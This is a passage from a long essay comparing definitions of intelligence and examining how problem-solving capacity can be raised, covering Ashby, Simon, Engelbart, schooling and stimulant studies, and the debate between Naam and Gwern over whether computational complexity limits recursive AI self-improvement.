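In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, rather than its performance on them. The calculation accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge and abilities it starts with), its experience, and generalisation difficulty, roughly how far the tasks differ from anything the system was prepared for. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at a card game, one after 10 games and the other after 200, the first is more intelligent on this definition.

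Suppose a student memorises all 1,023 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. The student can carry out a complex task perfectly, but under Chollet's definition this does not count as intelligence, because the student's experience already contained the whole solution. If someone moved one disk before the start, the memorised list would be useless. Chollet warns that unlimited priors or experience can produce systems that are very skilled but barely able to generalise, and he regards skill as only the output of intelligence. The complexity definition excludes memorised solutions only if the tester checks that solvers found their methods themselves.

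Learning efficiency is less suitable for judging a system that has finished learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines a physical version of it as the useful structure a system gains divided by the work it dissipates while learning. A trained system that no longer learns scores zero on this measure, but the paper denies that its intelligence is zero and uses a separate measure for what the system already has. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly accepts that learning skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

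Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy and that resist memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that these tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet does not offer his definition of intelligence as the only true one. His definition also needs a measure of complexity, since he uses the mathematics of program length to formalise generalisation difficulty.

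### Making complexity disappear

Schroeder's definition, a capacity to eliminate or decrease the complexity of information, fits the chessboard puzzle especially well. The solver faces an enormous number of arrangements before the insight, and only two numbers matter afterwards. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, describes intelligence in much the same way, as making hard problems easy.

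In *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information*, complexity depends on the number of components and how tightly they are bound together. Schroeder considers one customer's preferences more complex than a crowd's, even though the crowd has far more parts, because the crowd's behaviour is easier to predict. A shopkeeper can therefore simplify a problem by studying the crowd instead of trying to predict each customer.

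Not every simplification is intelligent, however. The planning office could simplify its work by throwing away half the applications. In the popular story of the Gordian knot, Alexander the Great cuts it with his sword. Schroeder calls the cut "questionably intelligent" and prefers an ancient version in which Alexander pulls out a pin, uncovers the ends of the rope and unties it. But cutting and untying the knot both remove its complexity, so the definition alone gives no reason to prefer untying it.

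A good simplification keeps what the solver needs, which depends on the solver's goal. Schroeder is reluctant to define intelligence by success, partly because cultures disagree about what counts as a solution. He adds that a falling stone is effective in a sense, because it follows an optimal path, yet nobody thinks stones are intelligent. These worries are reasonable, but leaving success out of the definition creates a worse problem, because we then can't tell good simplifications from bad ones.

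The definition also gives too little credit for coping with complexity that nobody can remove. A patient with diabetes, for example, cannot remove the connections between food, exercise and insulin.

### Predicting what will happen

Some researchers think intelligence is the ability to predict. On this view, which Chen traces mainly to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, the brain's most important function is to predict what will happen, check the prediction and correct any errors. For example, someone might allow 30 minutes to walk to school, find after 20 that they are only halfway, and start running. The definition also fits intelligence tests, many of which require people to work out the next number or shape in a series.

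But defining intelligence as prediction alone leaves out what people do with their predictions. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, the definition counts them as equally intelligent. It also counts a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. It covers spontaneous prediction, such as planning a route in advance, and reactive prediction, such as seeing that a truck is about to hit you.

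Complexity still matters if intelligence is defined as the ability to predict. Almost anyone can predict that the sun will rise, and nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin. Intelligence helps most between these extremes, when the outcome depends on several things that a person could know but has to consider together.

### The rivals and the four cases

Applying the four rival definitions to the hard cases gives roughly these verdicts.

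| Intelligence as | Calculator | Slime mould | Solving the chessboard puzzle | Planning office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals in many environments | Very low, because it succeeds in very few | Low, but better than acting at random | A small gain, for one more success | Low, because it achieves few of its goals |
| Learning efficiently | None, because it learns nothing | Very low, because its skill is inborn | High, if the solver can use the idea on other boards | Low, because it repeats its mistakes |
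| Reducing complexity | None, because it is not an agent | Some, because it reduces many paths to one | High | Very low, because it adds complexity |
| Predicting | Unclear | Low, because it follows chemicals already present | Unclear, because the insight is not a forecast | Possibly high, if it correctly forecasts its own delays |

Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score because it can do nothing but play chess, though it does that superbly. This is similar to the calculator's result in the table. Schroeder's definition deals best with the chessboard and the office but has trouble with the sword. Chollet's gives sensible results in all four cases, although it would give an equally low score to an expert who had stopped learning. If the complexity definition counts only methods that solvers find for themselves, none of the other definitions is clearly better.

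### Chen's comparison

In January 2026 Chen compared six definitions using Carnap's four tests. IQ tests have been fruitful in research on people, but they exclude infants and animals, and an AI model may have trained on similar questions. Defining intelligence as maximising reward is simple, but it can rate a child who grabs one marshmallow as more intelligent than a child who waits for more. Defining it as adaptation to an environment is closer to a consensus, and in one survey 56 per cent of respondents endorsed Wang's version, but bacteria adapt too. Learning efficiency is testable, but children learn some things better than adults, so intelligence would decline with age under this definition. Chen prefers a definition based on prediction, provided it includes the ability to benefit from the predictions.

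Chen is not entirely fair to the definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. Chen takes it to assume unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet treats unlimited experience as something a measure has to control for.

Chen's main objection to the sixth definition, complex problem solving, is that it is inexact. Chen argues that a task's complexity varies between test-takers, especially between people and machines with different hardware, and that no single definition captures it. This is true of "complexity" in the everyday sense, but Chen does not consider measures such as search effort, which do not depend on who takes the test. Since nobody can calculate search effort for most real tasks, the criticism still applies to the definition as people now use it.

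Chen's own definition has a similar weakness. Chen concedes that whether an animal benefits from licking its wound depends on whether the observer thinks licking helps the wound heal, but replies that the ordinary idea of intelligence is partly subjective anyway. Someone who defines intelligence by complexity could give the same reply.

Chen also worries that as problems get more complex, testers will no longer know the right answers. This is a serious difficulty for questions of ethics or policy, but some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, adding up the length of a delivery route takes a few minutes, however long the driver spent looking for a short one.

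### The man in the robot

Chen uses the example of the man in the robot to argue that defining intelligence as problem solving rewards strength and speed. But the robot does not change how many interacting variables the man can consider, so the example counts against measuring intelligence by the number of problems solved, and much less against defining it as a capacity to manage complexity.

Testers can also remove the robot's advantage by using a microworld, in which everyone acts through the same controls. Chen recommends microworlds for testing the Extended Predictive Hypothesis for this reason, and psychologists already use them to test complex problem solving. The robot may even be a problem for Chen's hypothesis, which counts having more possible actions as part of the ability to benefit, since a man with superhuman strength has many more possible actions.

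Other theorists would reject Chen's intuition that the man and the robot together are no more intelligent than the man. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence belongs to an agent in its context. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, can reach a museum in Manhattan by wandering the street grid, but only slowly. He gets there more often with directions in a notebook, so they consider him more intelligent with the notebook than without it. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not separately. To keep the context from including everything, they exclude things like oxygen, which Otto needs for every kind of task.

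This is a plausible account of how people solve problems, but it makes intelligence much harder to compare. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is always relative to particular tasks and that comparing agents in different contexts is ill-posed. If they are right, we can ask whether someone now does better at certain tasks in a certain setting, but it makes little sense to ask whether their general capacity has increased.

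### What the complexity definition keeps

The complexity definition describes a feature of tasks, while other definitions mostly describe what solvers do. It therefore lets us predict that intelligence will matter most in complex tasks, and the Hunters' figures for simple and complex jobs fit that prediction. Someone who defines intelligence as achieving goals can say that abler workers achieve more, but has no particular reason to expect the difference between workers to be larger in complex jobs.

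An experienced air traffic controller may learn almost nothing new during a shift, so learning efficiency hardly matters to the work. Predicting where one aircraft will be in two minutes is easy, but the work becomes hard when twelve aircraft are approaching two runways, because every instruction to one pilot changes what is safe for the others.

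## How can the capacity to manage complexity be raised?

Few people can multiply 4,738 by 6,259 in their heads, but most twelve-year-olds can do it on paper. The paper lets them break the problem into small multiplications and additions and keep the results in view, though their memory is no better than before. Someone with an extraordinary memory could manage without the paper.

People can raise the capacity to manage complexity by improving the solver's memory, speed or reasoning, or by changing the form in which the problem is presented. For human beings, the second approach has worked much better so far.

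### A response for every disturbance

Any solver that has to keep something steady needs enough different responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), called this the law of requisite variety. For example, a caretaker who wants to keep a hall comfortable might have three responses, which are to run the heating, run the cooling or leave both off.

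| Weather | Heating on | Both off | Cooling on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Cold | Very cold |
| Mild | Hot | Comfortable | Cold |
| Hot | Very hot | Hot | Comfortable |

With all three responses, the caretaker can make the hall comfortable in any weather. If the cooling breaks down, even a brilliant caretaker can't do that on a hot day.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a general formula:

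V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, the number of possibilities on a logarithmic scale. D is the set of disturbances, R is the set of responses, and E is the set of outcomes, which are the values taken by whatever the regulator is trying to keep steady. K is the variety that buffering absorbs. For example, 1,024 disturbances have a variety of 10 bits and 64 responses have a variety of 6 bits. Without buffering, the outcomes have a variety of at least 4 bits, so the regulator cannot reduce them to fewer than 16.

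A regulator can do better by acquiring more responses, which raises V(R). Someone can also insulate the hall, which raises K, so that fewer kinds of weather need a response. But the law sets only a minimum, and the caretaker still has to choose the right response, which is usually the hard part when many disturbances interact.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) proposed a machine that would choose solutions to society's problems. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so he thought it was futile to wait for a genius to solve these problems. Waiting for one would be like the Romans trying to breed stronger slaves instead of building an engine.

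Ashby's design treats solving a problem as selecting an answer. A child who doodles for long enough will write a correct equation, but incorrect ones just as readily. With experience, the child learns to reject the incorrect ones. Ashby's machine would likewise take candidate answers from a random source and reject them until one met a condition the designer set.

To show how a machine could select more than its designer does, Ashby imagines choosing between the only two plumbers he knows, a selection of one bit. That choice leads his secretary to find the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

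Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four units, each with a needle, that disturbed one another. When the needles left their central positions, the machine tried new settings from a random collection of about 300,000 combinations until the needles settled, so nobody had to work out the right settings in advance. Ashby hoped that a larger machine could find a way of organising society that kept unemployment below 100,000, violent crimes below ten a week and every family's income above £500 a year.

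The design breaks down when there are too many candidates. Ashby considers a problem with 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values. At one combination per second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and even a machine a trillion times faster would need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. If the form of the problem were changed so that the machine could test each component separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take little more than a day at one per second.

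Ashby knew that most searches are easier than the worst case. People can search in a model, as Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months. If small changes to a design have small effects, an engineer can improve it step by step. In the best case, each test eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so 20 tests are enough to find one in a million.

He also seems to have overestimated the size of the search in at least one case. He calculated that a machine checking a million possibilities per second would take nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each side in chess. This figure makes sense only if every piece moves on every turn. A player with ten pieces and six moves per piece has about 60 choices per turn, so there are about 13 million sequences, which the machine could check in about 13 seconds.

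The designer's conditions are a more serious difficulty. A government could meet all three of Ashby's conditions by conscripting the unemployed, imposing a permanent curfew and printing money until £500 bought very little. The machine would stop at this society because its instructions would not exclude it. To write conditions that exclude every such arrangement, the designer would have to understand much of the complexity the machine was meant to handle.

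### Two watchmakers

Separate testing saves so much time because a failure in one part doesn't spoil the others. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus answers the phone, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

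Suppose the phone rings with probability p while a watchmaker is adding a part. Completing an assembly of k parts then takes an average of ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p steps, including those lost to interruptions. If p is 0.01, Tempus finishes about 43 watches in every million attempts.

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |
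| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |

The figures in the first row come from *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), teaching notes for a computer systems course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By these figures, Hora is 1,973 times as fast as Tempus. Simon's answer was about 4,000 because he mistakenly compared the work lost per interruption instead of per assembly.

The second row shows that enlarging the solver can also work. If Tempus becomes ten times less prone to interruption, he almost catches up with Hora without changing his method. But he falls behind again as watches get bigger. At the lower rate of interruption, a watch with 10,000 parts takes Tempus about 22 million steps and Hora about 11,000. The system that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle used Hora's method.

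Few real systems separate as neatly as Hora's watch, so Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to even out with one another. Someone studying the building over a few hours can therefore treat each room almost as if the others didn't exist. Over several days the rooms do affect one another, but one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures.

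Simon thought that most natural and social systems were nearly decomposable, partly because systems built from stable parts have time to evolve. He also allowed that such systems may seem common because people fail to notice or understand the others. If so, our success with complexity partly reflects which problems we have been able to tackle.

Some problems, such as the dispute over the leaking roof, don't decompose into parts that can be solved separately. A safe with ten silent dials, each with 100 settings, takes an average of 50 billion billion tries to open. If each dial clicks at the right setting, a thief can solve the dials one at a time, which takes an average of only 500 tries. Saltzer gives the weather as another example of a problem that doesn't decompose. Meteorologists divide it into levels to make their models workable, but it is not really organised that way.

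Even when a problem can be divided into parts, someone has to find the right way to divide it. Saltzer warns that the correct hierarchy may be hidden among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. Changing the form of a problem can therefore take a great deal of intelligence, but once one person has done it, others can use the result.

### Tools, language and method

The engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted to make such changes systematically. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he argued that a person's effectiveness was unlikely to be limited by their intelligence. He listed four means of extending that effectiveness: artefacts, language, methods, and training in how to use them. He treated a person equipped with all four as a single system and proposed to redesign all of it, starting with a computer and a screen for each worker.

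Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he wanted to match existing intelligence to problems better, not make people more intelligent. He later accepted the term, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole system. This view resembles Barack and Jaegle's account of Otto and his notebook.

Engelbart expected small improvements to have large indirect effects. One of his examples is an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that copies lines from old drafts. Because rearranging a text would take little effort, a writer could try more versions, keep more elaborate notes and eventually plan more complicated work. To test the opposite case, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower, less precise and tiring. If all pencils were like that, he argued, people would calculate less and keep fewer records, and their ideas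 would develop differently.

Engelbart's brick shows that a bad tool makes writing harder, but it is weak evidence that better tools improve thinking, and Engelbart was proposing research rather than reporting its results. The early Tailorshop studies are more informative because intelligence started to matter once participants had a diagram of the business. A good diagram may therefore help the most able people the most. If so, improving tools and raising users' intelligence would each increase the benefit of the other.

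### Schooling, training and stimulants

Schooling is the best-supported way to raise a person's own capacity to manage complexity. People with more education have higher intelligence test scores, but this could be because able children stay in school longer. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this selection effect.

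Some of the studies compared the later scores of people who had scored the same in childhood, and found that each extra year of education added about 1.2 IQ points. Others used changes in the law that made pupils stay in school longer, and found a gain of about 2.1 points a year. The rest compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but have had different amounts of schooling, and found a gain of about 5.2 points a year.

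The effects of schooling appeared even in tests taken late in life, which counts against Gottfredson's claim that gains from education either fade or fail to generalise. But the gains may not be in g, the general factor of intelligence. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) studied about 1,100 Scots tested at ages 11 and 70, and the model that fitted the data best was one in which education improved particular skills and not g. The estimates also don't show that ten extra years of schooling would add ten times as much as one.

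Training working memory seemed more direct. In the dual n-back task, a person sees squares appear in different positions while hearing letters, and responds when either matches the one n steps earlier. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who practised the task for between 8 and 19 days improved on tests of fluid intelligence. Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) then gave one group 20 sessions of the task and another group 20 sessions of visual search, so that both would expect to improve. The first group got much better at dual n-back but did not improve on a broad set of ability tests.

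Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory training. The training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the control group had also done some kind of training. People seem to learn methods that suit the practised task but don't help with other kinds of problems.

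In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and three colleagues tested how stimulants affect people's performance on knapsack problems. Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. In each session they took a placebo or a single dose of methylphenidate, dexamphetamine or modafinil, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which.

People on the drugs worked longer and moved more items in and out of the knapsack, but they were no more likely to find the best set, and the value they packed fell slightly. With methylphenidate they took about 50 per cent longer than with the placebo. Their moves were less systematic, so each one achieved less, and the extra effort did not make up for this. Participants whose moves had been among the most productive on the placebo often fell below average on methylphenidate. Chance alone would tend to bring unusually good results closer to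 average on another day, but not push them below it. The trial tested single doses in healthy young adults on one kind of problem, so it provides little evidence about people with attention disorders.

### Larger brains, embryo selection and implants

A bigger or denser brain might raise capacity more than training does, but Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes why it would be hard to run. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy a person burns at rest. Communication uses about four fifths of the cortex's energy. A larger brain has longer connections, so signals take longer to arrive. Signals travel faster along thicker axons, the fibres that carry them, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40 per cent faster. At that rate, halving the travel time would take about four times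 as much energy.

Larger brains also need a larger share of their volume for wiring. In most mammals, they compensate by dividing into specialised areas with few long-distance connections, which is a form of decomposition.

Packing smaller neurons more tightly would shorten the connections between them but make their signals less reliable. Neurons produce signals by opening channels in their membranes, and heat can open a channel at random. In an axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

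These trade-offs make it hard to imagine a brain ten times as powerful, but they don't rule out smaller gains, since people already differ considerably in intelligence under the same physical laws. In a 2014 study that Scientific American cites, people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs.

Embryo selection would use the genetic part of these differences. Couples having fertility treatment would choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score, a prediction based on many genetic variants with small effects. Suppose the score accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in IQ across the population. The variance in scores among siblings is about half that among unrelated people, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.05 / 2), or about 2.4 points. The best of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean,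 which gives an expected gain of 2.8 points. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a similar gain of about 2.5 points.

The gain from selection grows with the square root of the variation a score explains, so a score that explained four times as much variation would double the gain. By 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were offering prospective parents predictions of intelligence. Nobody has yet measured whether the selected children turn out as predicted, and they will take about two decades to grow up. Gene editing has the added difficulty that intelligence involves thousands of variants, most with tiny effects.

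Brain implants are further from raising intelligence, although they have helped restore lost abilities. In trials reported by 2025, people with paralysis used them to move a cursor or produce speech. None of these trials was designed to show that an implant could improve a healthy person's reasoning. A faster connection to a computer might not help much either, because the bottleneck may be inside the brain. In work published in 2025, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but think and act at only about 10 bits per second.

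### A century of rising test scores

Average IQ rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, according to *The Emerging Role of Intelligence in the World of the Future* (Sternberg, 2018), though test publishers concealed the rise by repeatedly resetting the average to 100. Yet climate change, air pollution, inequality and antibiotic resistance remained, and some of these problems got worse. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist, concludes that raising IQ isn't enough where people's interests conflict. He suspects that schools and employers reward analytical skill so heavily that people neglect creativity, practical ability and wisdom.

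Sternberg's objection is serious for anyone who expects higher intelligence to solve society's problems, but a list of unsolved problems is biased evidence because it omits solved ones, such as smallpox, which people eradicated during the same century. It also cannot show how much worse things would have been if scores had stayed the same. He acknowledges, too, that his views go beyond what empirical research directly supports.

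A stronger reply is that the rise may not have been in g. If the whole distribution of g had moved up by 30 points, the share of people above the old score of 150 would have increased from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 11. A typical school class would have two or three children who would have been exceptional in 1900, and teachers would surely have noticed.

The pattern of gains also doesn't look like a rise in g. On a widely used American children's test, scores between 1947 and 2002 rose by about 24 points on finding similarities, but only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found a correlation of −0.38 between a test's g loading and its gain, so the gains tended to be smaller on the tests that measure g best. James Flynn, after whom psychologists named the rise, argued that modern life had taught people to classify things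 and reason about hypothetical cases.

This reply answers Sternberg's objection to the hopeful argument. But if g hardly rose, we can learn little from the century about what higher g would achieve, and it is no evidence that better schools and nutrition can raise g by 30 points. People may instead have acquired new mental tools, as Engelbart would have expected.

### Copies, speed and memory in machines

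Machines avoid many of the limits on brains. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on 20 per cent of a person's calories, but engineers can keep adding chips to a computer system. Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies, while every new human expert needs decades of upbringing and education.

How much the copies help depends on the problem. If it splits into 1,000 independent parts, 1,000 copies can work on all of them at once. If the copies have to search blindly for a single method, they can try 1,000 times as many candidates in the same time. This extends their reach by only about 10 units on Levin's scale, because each unit doubles the search. A thousandfold increase in speed has the same effect. Copies also tend to share weaknesses, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

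More memory could help in a different way. People decompose problems largely because their working memory is limited. A machine that could relate hundreds of variables at once would have less need to do so, and might manage some problems that people cannot divide. But having information available is easier than relating it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had every earlier disk move available when it made its mistakes, while the small model that completed a million moves was given only the latest one.

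## Do hard computations cap what intelligence can achieve?

A computer a thousand times as fast as today's could handle a thousand times as much data on some problems, but only ten more items on others. Computational complexity theory explains the difference. Even a very intelligent machine could not achieve much more than people do on a few kinds of problem, such as breaking a well-made code, but it would be less limited on most of the problems people care about. Some writers have therefore gone too far in concluding from the theory that such a machine could not achieve much more than people do overall.

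### What a thousandfold increase buys

A teacher taking the register reads out 30 names for a class of 30, and a class of 60 takes twice as long. If every pupil shakes hands with every other, 30 pupils make 435 handshakes and 60 make 1,770, about four times as many, because the number grows roughly as the square of the class size. The number of possible teams, of any size, doubles with each new pupil, because every earlier team can now be formed with or without that pupil. Thirty pupils allow about a billion teams, and 60 allow about a billion billion.

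Work is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. It is exponential if each added item multiplies it by a fixed amount. The table shows what happens when a computer that can handle at most 100 items in a day becomes 1,000 times as fast.

| How the work grows | Items per day before | Items per day after |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of items | 100 | 100,000 |
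| As the square | 100 | About 3,200 |
| As the cube | 100 | 1,000 |
| Doubles with each item | 100 | 110 |

A better method can help far more than a faster computer. If someone found a method whose work doubled only once for every 50 items added, the same thousandfold increase in speed would add about 500 items instead of 10. Finding better methods is a large part of why we would want greater intelligence, so it is misleading to treat more intelligence as just more computing power.

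For many useful problems, however, nobody has found a polynomial method. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if a computer can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a route through these twenty addresses shorter than 60 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone shown such a route can add up its length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Two examples are choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack and finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start (the travelling-salesman problem). Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

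### Can a mind design a much better mind?

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, applies this reasoning to the design of minds. He argues against the idea that an AI could design a more intelligent successor, which would do the same in turn, until intelligence increased enormously almost overnight. He draws an analogy to chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. The exact equations are impractical to solve for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows as the square of the system's size.

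Suppose designing intelligence is equally hard. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern Branwen, quotes Naam's original calculation that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Naam doesn't show his working, but the figure follows if the work a designer can do is proportional to its intelligence and the work needed grows as the square of the intelligence wanted. The AI can do twice as much work as the team, which is enough for √2, or about 1.41, times the team's intelligence, and that is about 70 per cent of the AI's own.

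This calculation assumes that the team could build only a mind equal to itself, although it has just built one twice as intelligent. Correcting this gives the successor an intelligence of 2 × √2, or 2.83, 41 per cent more than its designer's. Naam's updated essay gives about the same figure, 40 per cent, then 19 per cent for the next generation. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

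Two assumptions still keep the result low. Each designer gets the same time and hardware as the last, and each starts from scratch. The essayist Gwern points out that an AI could copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor with little effort. The table shows what happens when either assumption changes, still with squared difficulty and with the human team's intelligence set at 1.

| Generation | Same hardware, starting afresh | Same hardware, improving the last design | Hardware doubles each time, starting afresh |
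|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Third | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| Fourth | 3.7 | 6.8 | 16 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 8.6 | 32 |

If designers can improve the previous design, they only have to do the extra work, and intelligence rises by a little under 2 each generation without levelling off. This removes Naam's ceiling but supports his main point, because growth doesn't accelerate. Intelligence doubles each generation only if the hardware doubles too, and ten doublings would require about 1,000 times as much hardware.

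Naam also cites Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. This has not led to an explosion, because each doubling has taken roughly the same amount of time. That is reasonable evidence against a sudden takeoff, but steady doubling is exponential growth, and it looks much more like the last column than the first.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows whether the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, or faster, or more slowly. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from several quantities that nobody knows precisely. More recently, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam has argued from measurements of AI research, which are more relevant than an analogy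 with chemistry.

### Gwern's eight steps

Naam's essay is one version of a broader argument that hard computations will prevent AI from having large effects. Gwern reconstructs it in eight steps:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
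4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together have only small consequences.
8. Therefore, the arrival of intelligent AIs would change little in the long run.

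Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. His main objection to the first is that a problem's complexity class usually describes how hard it is to solve exactly in the worst case. Finding good answers to ordinary cases may be much easier. For example, quicksort, a popular way of sorting lists, can take time that grows as the square of the list's length. Merge sort never does, but programmers often prefer quicksort because it is usually faster.

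Specialised programs also do surprisingly well on satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of finding true and false values that meet a list of conditions. Gwern cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose program turned a satellite-scheduling problem into a satisfiability problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. It found a plan without undoing a single choice. Although the number of combinations was astronomical, the problem's structure helped the program find one that worked.

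In practice, an exponential method can be faster than a polynomial one. For 100 items, a polynomial method whose work grows as the tenth power of the number of items takes 10²⁰ steps. An exponential method whose work starts at one step and grows by 1 per cent with each item takes about three. The exponential method becomes slower only above about 9,000 items.

### The shortest route through 81,998 bars

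The travelling-salesman problem shows how much ingenuity can achieve on an NP-hard problem. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a claim in the Washington Post that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is roughly right for a laptop that tries every route, since checking about 25 billion billion routes at a billion per second would take some 800 years. But a method from 1962, which builds the best route out of the best routes through smaller groups of cities, needs only about two billion steps. With 60 cities, the same method would take more than 100,000 years at a billion steps per second, so larger problems required new ideas.

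In 2025, the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues found the shortest walking route through 81,998 South Korean bars. The number of possible routes is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. One program searched for short routes, while another calculated a lower limit on the length of any route.

The second program first solves an easier problem, in which the traveller can split and send half a person down each branch of a fork. The fractions on the links at each bar must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. Every real route obeys this rule, so the length of the best fractional answer is a lower limit on the length of any real route. The program then brings the fractional answer closer to a real route by adding more rules that every real route obeys, such as requiring the links between any group of bars and the rest to total at least two. When new rules stop helping enough,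 the program picks a link and considers the routes that use it separately from those that don't. Once the lower limit reaches the length of the best known route, the program has proved that no shorter route exists.

The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun's program took less than an hour to find a route less than 0.1 per cent longer than the shortest. It found the shortest route the next day, but the team didn't yet know that it was the shortest. The whole project took three months and about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

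As with knapsack problems, the number of items is a poor guide to difficulty. Finding an earlier route through 49,603 historic sites in the United States took about 231 years of processor time, and the search split into 830,505 subproblems. The Korean search split into only 2,121, perhaps because the team chose more carefully how to split the problem. They wondered, though, whether they had just been lucky.

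The largest traveling salesman problem that anyone has solved exactly has 85,900 points and comes from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The university's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* lists about 136 years of processor time for the computation, which ended in 2006. In 1954, the largest solved problem had 49 cities.

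No one has yet found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is proven to be the shortest. Yuichi Nagata found the best route so far in October 2025. It is about 7.5 million kilometres long and, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible route. It is 44 metres shorter than the previous record, and all the improvements since September 2003 have shortened the route by only about 0.02 per cent.

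A more intelligent planner would therefore have very little to gain on this problem. Gwern suggests that a shipping company could get well ahead of its rivals by removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of inefficiency from its planning. If the company's only problem is to find the shortest route, good programs have probably already removed most of that inefficiency. The company could still save a lot by changing the problem, for example by persuading neighbours to accept deliveries on the same day. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at finding their way but do well once someone puts lines or barcodes on the floor.

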